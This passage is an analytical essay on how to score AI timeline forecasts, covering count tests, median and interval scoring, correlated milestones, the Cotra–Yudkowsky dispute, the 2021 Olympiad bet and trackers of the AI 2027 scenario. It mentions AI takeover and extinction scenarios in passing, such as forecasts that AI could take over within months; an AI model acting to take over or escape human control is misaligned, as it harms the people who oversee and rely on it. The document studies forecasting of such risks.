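AI lists are much shorter. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 questions a 22% chance of happening by the cutoff. The expected count is 4.4, and if the events are independent, the standard deviation is 1.9. A count of 9 would be 2.5 standard deviations above the expected count, which suggests that the forecaster underestimated the pace of progress.

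Seismologists use a similar check, called the number test, which *EarthquakeNPP* (2024) describes. They simulate a forecast many times and find how often it produces at least as many earthquakes as occurred and how often at most as many. If either share is tiny, the forecast fails. For the 20 AI questions, 9 or more events would occur only 1.9% of the time if the events were independent.

The count needs only rough forecasts, and *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* used quartiles. But a count that matches the forecasts, like good calibration, doesn't show skill. Errors can also cancel out, for example if a forecaster expects too much progress in robotics and too little in AI mathematics. Counting each subject separately would reveal this, as long as the scorekeeper chooses the subjects before looking at the results.

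### Forecasters who gave only one date

Many well-known AI forecasts consist of a single date, and how to score one depends on what the forecaster meant by it. If the date is a median, meaning that the forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to come before or after it, Taggart and colleagues show how to score it fairly. The scorekeeper replaces any forecast or event date after the cutoff with the cutoff itself, then measures the distance between the two dates.

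In the example, the early forecaster's median is 3.5 years and the late forecaster's is 13.9, which is capped at the 5-year cutoff. The average error is 1.53 years for the early forecaster and 0.58 for the late one, so the late forecaster, who is correct, scores better. But all medians after the cutoff get the same score. If one person's median for a milestone is 2030 and another's is 2060, this method can't distinguish between them before 2030, whatever happens.

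A range can be scored in much the same way. If the range covers the middle half of a forecaster's probability, its score is a quarter of its width, plus the distance from the range to the event if the event falls outside it. Every date after the cutoff is again moved back to the cutoff, and lower scores are better. The early forecaster's range runs from 1.4 to 6.9 years and scores 0.94, while the late forecaster's runs from 5.8 to 27.7 years and scores 0.58.

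Taggart and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reward honest reports of the mean, or average expected date, before all the dates are known. Suppose two people give an event an 80% chance of happening in year 1. One puts the other 20% on year 11, for a mean of 3 years, and the other puts it on year 31, for a mean of 7. After ten years, there is no basis for scoring one above the other, because their forecasts for those years were identical. No scoring rule rewards honest reports of a forecaster's "most likely year" either, even when all the dates are known.

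The scorekeeper can also turn a median into a full curve by assuming a shape. Lehmann suggests assuming a constant yearly risk when a long-range forecast gives only a single probability. A 10% chance of an earthquake within 30 years then becomes a 3.8% chance within the first 11. For a median of m years, the probability of the event within c years is G(c) = 1 − 0.5^(c/m).

The assumption of constant risk works fairly well for the October 2026 Metaculus forecast of the first general AI system. A constant risk calculated from the median alone gives a 21% chance by March 2028 and 82% by October 2036, close to the forecasters' own 25% and 75%.

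Assuming a constant risk can badly misrepresent a forecaster who is confident that nothing will happen soon. If the forecaster's median is ten years away, a constant risk implies a 29% chance within five years, while a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years implies 11%. If the event happens within five years, the Brier score is 0.50 under constant risk and 0.80 under the bell curve. The scorekeeper should therefore try several plausible distributions and trust a ranking only if it holds for all of them.

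A statement such as "AI will do this by 2030" doesn't specify a median date, because the speaker might mean a 55% chance or a 99% chance. The best option is to ask the speaker which probability they meant, if possible before the outcome is known. Otherwise, the scorekeeper can score the statement at both a low and a high probability and report both results, or record a hit or miss after the deadline without calculating a score.

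### When milestones share causes

The standard deviation of 1.9 for the 20-question list assumes that the events are independent. AI milestones tend to move together, which makes the count vary more. For a list of n questions that each have probability p, the variance of the count is np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where ρ is the correlation between any two outcomes. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation rises to 4.8:

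| 20 questions at 22% each | Independent | Pairwise correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected events | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Standard deviation | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Distance of 9 events from the forecast | 2.5 standard deviations | About 1 standard deviation |
| Chance of 9 or more events | 1.9% | About 20% |
| Chance of no events | 0.7% | About 26% |

The last two figures in the right-hand column come from a beta-binomial model, in which the pace of progress raises or lowers the chance of every event together. If the questions were independent, nine events would be strong evidence against the forecast, and zero events would be strong evidence that the forecaster was too optimistic. Both counts are unremarkable if the questions are correlated.

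Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps. With a correlation of 0.3, the count from 20 questions is as informative as the count from three independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to no more than 3.3. Even a correlation of 0.05 would reduce the shortfall on short-range yes-or-no questions in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* from about 2.2 standard deviations to 1.3.

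Earthquake forecasters have the same problem, because one earthquake often sets off others. The number test originally assumed that counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. In *Earthquake Number Forecasts Testing*, Kagan (2016) argues that this assumption is wrong and considers the negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter for clustering. In *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026), a test based on unusually busy weeks rejected the Poisson forecasts but not those with one extra parameter for clustering.

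Results on AI benchmarks (standard tests of ability) suggest that milestones have strong common causes. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank AI models. The median correlation is 0.73 overall and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a single factor accounts for 79.4% of the variation in leading models' scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds that one number per model predicts benchmark scores well, but not perfectly, because some models are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics.

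These figures show that a model that is good at one test tends to be good at others. They don't estimate ρ, which measures whether milestones tend to arrive early or late together, compared with what forecasters expected. The 0.3 in the table is only an illustration. A scorekeeper who doesn't know the true value can repeat the calculation with several values of ρ and see whether the conclusion changes.

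Shared causes also exaggerate differences in log scores. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI progress will be fast, in which case each of 20 milestones has a 60% chance of happening. If progress is slow, each has a chance of just under 6%. A careful forecaster who knows all this gives each milestone 22%. A bold forecaster assumes that progress will be fast and says 60% every time. If progress is fast and 12 milestones happen, adding up the log scores puts the bold forecaster 9.7 bits ahead, which looks overwhelming. But the two disagreed only about whether progress would be fast. The careful forecaster gave that a 30% chance and the bold one treated it as certain, so the real lead is only 1.7 bits.

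Paleka and colleagues warn that, because of this, betting boldly on a shared cause is a good way to win a forecasting contest. The winner of one contest in 2022 admitted to choosing answers to maximize the chance of coming first rather than to get each one right. When many people or AI systems compete, the top scorer may have been lucky in a bet on one shared cause.

One remedy is to group milestones that could share a cause and average the scores within each group before comparing forecasters. Taggart and colleagues did this with their flood forecasts, averaging the scores from eight places along the river system each time a forecast came out, because the same storm could flood several of them. They also used a statistical test that allows for similar results from one forecast to the next. For AI, three proofs from the same new model would count as one group, and a ranking that depends on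 that group alone would deserve little trust.

Paleka and colleagues also recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. The forecasts must be made at different times, because predictions made on one day can all depend on the same guess even if their deadlines are years apart. For example, a scorekeeper could take forecasts made in 2018, 2021 and 2024 and score each set two years later. A forecaster who scored best in all three periods would need to have been right about more than one change in AI progress.

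## Testing claims about who was right on general AI

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on when transformative AI might arrive. People call it Bio Anchors because it starts from estimates of how much computation the human brain and evolution needed. Cotra compared those estimates with the growth in computing power that AI companies could afford. Her median date was about 2050, and she gave a 15% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036.

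Unless today's systems already count as transformative, the event is still censored, and the record so far shows only that it had not happened by the cutoff date. That is not enough to support the view, now held by many people, that that median was a failure and that events have vindicated those who expected earlier dates.

### The case against the 2050 median

In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement had held bad AI timelines, reached them by invalid reasoning and promoted them at the expense of saner views. His main example was Cotra's median. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's report represented their thinking, and that his institute should expect funding decisions based on roughly those views. As he remembered it, Open Philanthropy leaders who disagreed with Cotra mostly expected AI even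 later.

Yudkowsky rejected the defence that such forecasts also allowed for early arrival. He compared them to an expert in an expensive suit telling passengers, just after their ship has hit an iceberg, that it has a 10% chance of sinking within a week. Passengers who had started towards the lifeboats would sit down again.

Scoring can test whether the dates were bad, but not whether they determined how money was spent. One reply said that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than Yudkowsky described. Yudkowsky pointed to a contest for essays challenging the organization's views, and said all the prizes had gone to arguments for later dates and lower risk. Grant records would be better evidence of what influenced the funding than any forecast.

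In another exchange, a friend of Cotra's had argued that Yudkowsky was overstating his lead on dates. Cotra gave general AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, with perhaps 10 points of that falling between 2025 and 2036. A rival might have given that period 40%. If general AI arrives then, the rival will have given it four times the probability that Cotra did, a lead of 2 bits. Some early forecasters had also lost credit by putting a lot of probability on dates that had since passed without general AI arriving. The friend added that comparing medians makes disagreements look more extreme than comparing probabilities for the same deadline.

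Another reply was that forecasts can be too early as well as too late. Anthropic publicly expected what it calls a "country of geniuses" in a data centre by early 2027, and other prominent forecasts also named 2027. If those dates prove much too early, Cotra deserves some credit for arguing for later ones.

According to the same reply, Yudkowsky had also implied dates. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that people conceiving a child then might have "a fair chance" of seeing the child reach kindergarten, which suggests a median of about 2028. By the reply's reasoning, these implied forecasts will have done worse than Cotra's explicit one if AI that could destroy humanity comes only after 2037. The bet with Caplan has its own selection problem, because no one would be alive to record the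 result if Yudkowsky won.

Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than saying something wrong. He said his reply to Cotra was that neither of them knew the date and that her premises were clearly false. He would give the direction of her error only if she insisted, and would then say that her dates were too late.

### What each outcome would be worth

Some invented numbers, close to those in the dispute, show how much is at stake. Suppose two people made these forecasts several years ago:

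| Date of general AI | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Lead if this happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2026 | 30% | 5% | Early, by 2.6 bits |
| 2027–2036 | 40% | 10% | Early, by 2.0 bits |
| Later or never | 30% | 85% | Late, by 1.5 bits |

If general AI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the late forecaster is ahead for now. That forecaster gave non-arrival by then a 95% probability and the early forecaster gave it 70%, so scoring both forecasts at that date gives the late forecaster a lead of 0.44 bits. A scorekeeper who waited for general AI to arrive before scoring would miss this lead.

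If general AI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the late forecaster leads by only 0.44 bits. Given that outcome, the early forecast implies a 57% chance of arrival in 2027–2036 and the late forecast implies 10.5%. Arrival in those years would therefore gain the early forecaster 2.44 bits relative to the late one, for a net lead of 2 bits.

Even the final answer would be only modest evidence of skill. If the early forecaster's probabilities are right, that person can expect to finish 1.1 bits ahead. If the late forecaster's are right, the late forecaster can expect to finish 0.9 bits ahead. For comparison, seeing a coin land heads once gives one bit of evidence that it is two-headed rather than fair.

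"I don't know" can be included in the same comparison only after someone turns it into probabilities. Suppose it means a probability of one third for each row of the table. It would then beat the late forecast by 1.7 bits if general AI arrived in 2027–2036 and lose to it by 1.35 bits if general AI came later or never. At the end of 2026, it would be 0.51 bits behind the late forecast, further behind than the early forecaster. Someone who divided the future into decades instead would get different numbers from the same "I don't know".

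Yudkowsky can still earn credit for giving a direction, though. Cotra put about half of her probability before 2050. If the date does fall before then, a critic who predicted only that can outscore her by at most about one bit, and must have been certain to gain that much. To earn more, the critic would have to say how much earlier.

### What counts as general AI

In the illustration, which forecaster is ahead depends on whether the definition of general AI is worded to include the systems of 2026. If it includes them, the early forecaster is ahead by 2.6 bits. If it doesn't, the late forecaster is ahead by 0.44 bits. The difference is about 3 bits, more than either forecaster could gain from any later date.

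Cotra defined transformative AI as software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, which she translated into a tenfold acceleration of world economic growth, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. Growth has not come close to that rate. Even this demanding definition leaves room for argument, because it assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable. Someone could claim that a system already qualifies and that businesses have been slow to adopt it.

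Other definitions are easier to meet. A program that writes poems, describes pictures and produces working code would have struck many people 20 years ago as general AI, and some still argue that it is. If someone meant such a program when they gave general AI a 40% chance by 2036, their forecast does not measurably disagree with Cotra's 15%, because the two forecasts use different definitions.

Forecasts that Cotra made in January 2026 show how much the wording matters. She gave a 10% chance to the near-full automation of AI research and development by the end of that year, 5% to AI that outperforms top human experts, and 2.5% to AI that can sustain itself without people. A headline might call any of these "general AI". The first probability is four times the last, a difference of 2 bits, although the forecaster and the deadline are the same.

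Forecasters can also change their definitions between forecasts. In 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040, partly because she had lowered the threshold for what counted, which was the first reason she listed. She had originally pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work in AI research, because that would soon lead to the rest.

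A fair comparison uses one definition of general AI and considers what each forecaster would have predicted under it at the time. Where that is unclear, it is better to publish scores for every forecaster under both a strict and a loose reading. Applying the loose reading to someone who predicted an early date and the strict reading to someone who predicted a late one would make both look right.

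### Checking the report's assumptions

Some parts of Cotra's report can be scored without deciding what counts as general AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares the report's assumptions with actual outcomes, using a review by John Crox and data from Epoch AI. Cotra's estimates of how quickly companies would raise their spending and how quickly computing would get cheaper were close. She left out the growing length of training runs. Her worst error was on algorithmic progress, the discovery of methods that get more out of the same computing power. She assumed about 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%.

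Together, these assumptions implied that the effective computing power behind AI would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the implied rate multiplies it by about 600 and the actual rate by about 140,000.

This comparison is better evidence against the 2050 median than the general impression that AI is moving fast. Growth over a fixed period could have come out above or below the forecast, so early-resolution bias doesn't explain the error. It also covers the assumptions that held up. When Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the estimate for general AI moved to 2030. That is still a forecast, and it depends on a guess built into the model about how much computing power general AI needs.

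Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part she had studied least, and she based her estimate of it mainly on one paper about image recognition. But her report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median. If she was so unsure of an important input, her probabilities should have been more spread out.

The same check gives Yudkowsky a mixed result. He was right that 2050 was probably too late. He also expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the report's calculations irrelevant, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that this had not happened by early 2026. Others disagree, citing models that improve their answers by using more computation to reason before replying. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky's reasoning still worked because he expected general AI to arrive early through either existing methods or new ones, and existing methods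 improved fast enough.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, went through the spreadsheet for Cotra's report, changed each assumption to what he thought more likely, and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky objected that a method which yields 2030 or 2050 depending on the user's assumptions only makes an intuition look more rigorous. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they still played a central part. If Yudkowsky is right, an accurate date from the model would be stronger evidence for the judgment of the person who chose the assumptions than for the method.

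### One bit from the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky has one clear win on a question with a deadline. In November 2021, he and Paul Christiano discussed whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano, who set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16%.

Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit if none did, because his 92% probability of no gold was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. If the true chance of gold were just under 12%, neither could expect to gain. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google reported gold-medal results, and Christiano later confirmed that the question had resolved "yes".

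The deadline has passed, so the result is free of early-resolution bias. It puts Yudkowsky only one bit ahead of Christiano because both thought gold unlikely. Christiano had invited Yudkowsky to name a higher probability in advance if he wanted more credit. A commenter who gave gold a 30% chance scored 0.9 bits better than Yudkowsky and 1.9 bits better than Christiano, but hardly anyone cites that forecast.

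Christiano at first wrote that a reader who trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. A commenter thought this was far too strong because neither had spent much time on the question, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the advice to a footnote. He also thought the bet was weak evidence about their deeper disagreements, such as whether AI progress would be smooth, because mathematics had attracted little investment and had no clear trend to extrapolate.

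Before the contest, Christiano gave transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040 and said that a gold medal might raise this to 40%, which would double the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. So the medal was evidence for earlier dates as well as for Yudkowsky, and a reader can accept that it supports earlier dates while giving it little weight as evidence for Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for more bets. Yudkowsky named several things that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within a four-year period before AI ends the world. But Christiano saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was visibly about to end. The Olympiad question was one of the few that could be settled soon, so its result came to represent a much larger argument.

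### Eight medians from 2017

Yudkowsky included "Oxford EA", the effective altruists based in Oxford, in his criticism. In response, a former member of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, described a 2017 exercise in which well-known staff each drew a forecast distribution for general AI without seeing the others' curves. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

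This answer is good evidence of what people in Oxford believed. Five of the eight had medians of 2034 or earlier, well before Cotra's 2050. The organizer's claim that the dates had held up well is harder to judge, because seven of the eight are still in the future. The organizer reported all eight figures, but did so eight years later, in reply to a criticism that the figures helped to answer, and might have kept them private if they had looked worse.

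A rough score is possible if each person saw a constant yearly risk from 2017 onwards. The table compares the other dates with 2034, the most common one:

| Median in 2017 | Chance of no general AI by 2026 | Lead over the 2034 forecaster if it has not arrived | Lead if it arrived in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 41% | −0.76 bits | 0.52 bits |
| 2034 | 69% | 0 | 0 |
| 2054 | 84% | 0.29 bits | −0.84 bits |
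| 2079 | 90% | 0.38 bits | −1.48 bits |

If general AI has not arrived, the person who predicted 2079 has the best score so far and the person who predicted 2024 has the worst. If a 2026 system qualifies, the order reverses, and the person who predicted 2024 has the best score despite being two years early.

None of these leads is large. The 2024 forecaster's median date has passed without general AI, but this happens to well-calibrated forecasters about half the time. The forecaster has lost less than one bit, and may still be the clearest example in a discussion of general AI of an early forecaster who has already lost anything.

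### Whether a change of mind is evidence

With so little to score, people often use the forecasters' own revisions as a substitute. Cotra's are the best known:

| Transformative AI | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Median | About 2050 | About 2040 |

Cotra calculated that the first row implied a threefold increase in the odds, or 1.6 bits. This increase was larger than the Olympiad result would justify, and it came before ChatGPT. She attributed the changes largely to more thinking and conversations rather than to events.

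That makes the revision weak evidence about the date. One critic noted that Cotra had moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and suspected that social pressure had shaped both forecasts. Alexander doubted this, because she had used the only suitable study of algorithmic progress she knew of, which left her little freedom to choose that number. Cotra described pressure in both directions. Big changes would make her earlier work look unreasonable, but most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and very little that they were too early.

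In January 2026, Cotra forecast the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that AI could complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15. By early March, the best estimate for the leading model was already about 12 hours, up from about five, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she called her forecast much too conservative.

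She was probably right. If the length had kept doubling a little less than twice a year, it would have reached about 35 hours by December. But this forecast was also judged ten months early, when the best result to date could show that it was too low but not that it was too high. The measurement was rough too, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

A forecaster whose probabilities are right can't predict which way the next revision will go, because the forecast should already include any predictable change. Several revisions in the same direction therefore suggest that the original forecast was flawed. In Cotra's case, the error in her growth rates also suggests this, and it is stronger evidence than the direction of her revisions.

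A forecaster's date can also move without any news, because time passes. If someone thinks general AI is equally likely to arrive in any year that it hasn't yet arrived, and their median is ten years away, it will still be ten years away next year, so the calendar date moves a year later. A forecaster who keeps saying "2035" as the years pass has in effect become more bullish. During 2025, one researcher's median for the full automation of AI research moved from about January 2032 to January 2034. The passing of the year could explain at most half of that two-year delay.

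Readers can also think a forecast has moved when only the reported statistic has changed. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers compared the group's old most likely year with the median from its new model. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its median is later than its most likely year, so this comparison shows a delay even if nobody's views have changed.

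Anyone who had treated revised forecasts as results would have concluded in 2025 that the forecasters who predicted later dates were right, and would then have had to reverse that conclusion. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an AI that companies would rather keep than all their human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Larger changes followed in November.

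*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the group's forecasters now expect AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows it down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, previously gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he now expects superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in the year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. Christiano, who once gave transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

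These people follow the subject closely, and a reader who doesn't should take their judgement seriously. But they did not reach it independently. Many of the revisions were responses to one report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. Patel cites the same report and interviewed Christiano that month. A reader who has already accounted for METR's finding should not count it again each time another expert cites it.

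In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) had largely endorsed METR's findings but grew less comfortable with that position after more reflection. Tadepalli argues that METR's report is evidence about the automation of AI research, while people with late timelines usually doubt the step after that. They think that getting from there to AI that beats experts in every field will need data from outside AI research, which is slow to collect. METR did not study that step, so they have little reason to change their forecasts because of its report.

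Someone who finds the revisions persuasive can still use them to estimate who will win. In the illustration with two forecasters, if nothing qualifies by the end of 2026, the early forecaster wins only if general AI arrives in 2027–2036. Anyone who puts the chance of that above 50% would therefore favour the early forecaster. Most of the people who revised their dates in November 2026 would put it far higher, but that is also a forecast, and it can't be scored as correct until general AI arrives.

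## Testing claims about detailed AI scenarios

Some of the best-known AI forecasts are stories that describe the future year by year. A single scenario can contain dozens of claims, few of them with probabilities. Admirers have credited three of these scenarios with unusual foresight: "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021) by Daniel Kokotajlo, "Situational Awareness" (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and AI 2027 (April 2025) by Kokotajlo and four co-authors.

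A detailed scenario can be a good forecast even if some of its claims are wrong. If ten independent claims each have an 80% chance of being true, there is only an 11% chance that all ten are. It is fairer to score a fixed list of the claims that have come due. Claims that are not yet due need a measure that could show events running behind schedule as well as ahead of it.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

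In the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo's essay, "He got it all right," but listed exceptions. The essay expected US limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and expected AI to start beating people at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. Alexander noted that the period from mid-2025 to 2026 was still to come. He was a co-author of AI 2027, which the post announced.

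That period ends this month, so early-resolution bias is now a small problem for the essay. Kokotajlo has also gone through it year by year in an interview with Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. These are some of the predictions they discussed:

| Prediction | Year given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model costs over $100 million, and revenue covers it | 2023 | Right |
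| The US and China clash over chips | 2024 | Happened in 2022 |
| No company trains a much bigger model | 2024 | Some did |
| The chip shortage eases | 2024 | It got worse |
| AI propaganda surges and splits the internet by ideology | 2024–2026 | Mostly wrong |
| Running models for longer matters more than making them bigger | 2025 | Right |
| AI writes most of a popular LessWrong post | 2025 | Apparently wrong |
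| AI assistants arrive | 2026 | Right |

The table can't give a hit rate, because Collier and Kokotajlo chose what to discuss after they knew the outcomes. It does show that some of the essay's predictions were too early and others were too late or too low, which would not have happened if Kokotajlo had simply expected everything early. He expected new chip factories too soon, but the chip restrictions and the Diplomacy result came earlier than he predicted. He also predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he now says the number is in the billions.

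The larger problem is that the essay became famous because it was accurate. If twenty people had written similar essays in 2021, each with a 5% chance of doing this well by luck, the chance that at least one did would be 64%, and people would now be reading that one. Without a list of the other scenarios from 2021, nobody can say how surprising this one's success is.

Luck is unlikely to explain all of the essay's accuracy. The essay described programs that predict text becoming chatbots, then writing notes to themselves before answering, and then working as agents. Getting the steps, their order and their rough dates right is harder than getting one date right. Kokotajlo says he reasoned about the obvious next step each time but "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

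The essay is therefore good evidence that Kokotajlo understood where language models were heading, but weaker evidence that he can predict when later developments will happen. A collection of other scenarios written in 2021 could strengthen or weaken that judgement. When asked how far the essay should raise confidence in AI 2027, Kokotajlo answered "not zero, but not infinite either". AI 2027 covers a shorter period than the essay, but its accuracy depends on more technological changes. It is also a cleaner test, because people began checking it soon after publication, before they knew how accurate it would be.

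### How fast the world is moving through AI 2027

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. During 2027 they automate coding and then AI research, and superintelligence follows within about a year. The scenario's most important dates are still in the future, so its authors measure how quickly the world is moving along the path they described. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace in February 2026.

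In effect, the measure divides the time it took to reach a given level in the scenario by the time it took in reality. In the scenario, the leading company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so the actual pace was between a third and a half of the scenario's. The authors calculated 44%.

The scenario's takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, runs from January to December 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the overall pace of 0.65 puts the takeoff 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

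This method avoids censoring. The scenario's superintelligence was still in the future in February 2026, but a company's revenue or a test score has a value on any day, and that value can be above or below the scenario's. The February results included both:

| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualized revenue of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
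| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over rival US companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The coding test shows how a missed prediction can look nearly correct when the starting score is ignored. An early review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, credited Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% in late September 2025 and called that "remarkably close" to the target. But the best score was already 72% when the scenario came out. *AI 2027* had predicted a gain of 13 points, so reaching 82% achieved 77% of the predicted gain, a month late. By its authors' own count, the gain by mid-2025 was only 2.5 points, or 19% of the prediction. The two reviews also disagree about the scores, since the early one gave Opus 4.1, an August model, 80%, while the authors gave it 74.5%.

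### What the pace figure assumes

Calculating a single pace for the whole scenario requires deciding how to combine the measures. The authors averaged within categories first, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The authors preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than predictions about what AI can do. This is reasonable, but a reader who saw only "65%" would not know that another defensible method gave 84%.

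The measured pace can also be too low because the starting point was overestimated, even if progress is as fast as predicted. Uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI companies' own software research, had the lowest pace in February, at 17%, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of uplift in April 2025 since writing the scenario. Suppose they had predicted a rise from 1.2 to 1.4, but uplift actually rose from 1.05 to 1.25. It would have grown by exactly the predicted amount, but its measured pace would be 25%, because only the last 0.05 of the rise is above the assumed starting point.

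In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, with 75% as their central figure. Part of the rise was real, because by spring revenue was further ahead of the scenario than before and the leading company's valuation had roughly caught up. But Lifland and his co-authors had also changed the list, removing the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and had begun to estimate public and internal uplift separately.

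There was a case for dropping old predictions because they are weak evidence of the current pace, but they still belong in a record of how well the authors forecast. Removing the disappointing coding result probably raised the average, while removing the computing predictions, most of which were on pace, may have lowered it. Publishing the August figure for both the old and new lists would have shown how much of the increase came from events rather than from the change in the list.

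The authors kept their largest error, which was on a survey measure of how much attention the public pays to AI. They felt that AI had become much more prominent even though the survey showed no progress, and wondered whether they should have chosen another measure. A reader objected that such impressions come disproportionately from people who already follow AI. One author agreed that readers with no other information should trust the measure over the authors' impressions.

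The most doubtful assumption is that the past pace helps predict what will happen in 2027. So far the scenario has mostly described steady improvement, much of which people who expect no intelligence explosion could also have predicted. If two views assign the same probability to what happened in 2025 and 2026, those events are not evidence for one view over the other. The authors expect some evidence before the takeoff, but in February they wrote that it would be hard to be highly confident by the end of 2026 about whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

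Pace is harder to measure for events that the authors described in words. In February they judged most of these events to be on schedule. In August they called the section on mid-2026 "more of a miss", mainly because China had apparently not merged its AI projects or made computing power an overriding priority. They also doubted that the leading US companies had reached the scenario's level of security. But they found that Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the six months they had predicted.

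### A tracker with no category for a miss

An independent tracker, which began as a way to answer sceptical friends, follows 53 predictions from AI 2027. In April 2026 its results were:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

In the tracker's headline figure, 27 of 53 predictions, or 51%, were confirmed, ahead or on track. The 53 include 22 undecided predictions, marked "emerging" or "not yet testable". Without those, the same 27 are 87% of the remaining 31. Neither figure is a hit rate, because both count "ahead" and "on track" predictions that the tracker has not confirmed. Only 14 of the 53, or 26%, were marked confirmed.

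None of the tracker's six categories is for a prediction that failed. The lowest is "behind", which suggests that the event will still happen. The tracker's clearest example of a "behind" prediction is the 85% coding score for mid-2025. That deadline had passed months earlier, so the prediction was a miss under a passed-deadline rule. Without a category for misses, a prediction can move from "behind" to "confirmed" years late, and the final record could contain no failures.

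The tracker's author noticed that predictions about security and government were coming true earlier than predictions about what AI can do. The pattern may be real, but early-resolution bias could explain part of it. In April 2026, a prediction for 2027 could be "ahead" if the event had already happened but could not yet be late, whereas predictions of test scores for 2025 could be either. A fairer comparison would use only security and capability predictions with the same deadlines.

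It can also be hard to decide which sentence of a story an event matches. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws on its own, an ability that came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. The tracker matched this to an AI that the scenario introduces in early 2027, which made the event about a year early by its count. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) also matched it to an earlier passage, in which an AI of late 2025 becomes a good hacker because it has learned to code. The event was on time or a few months late by that reading.

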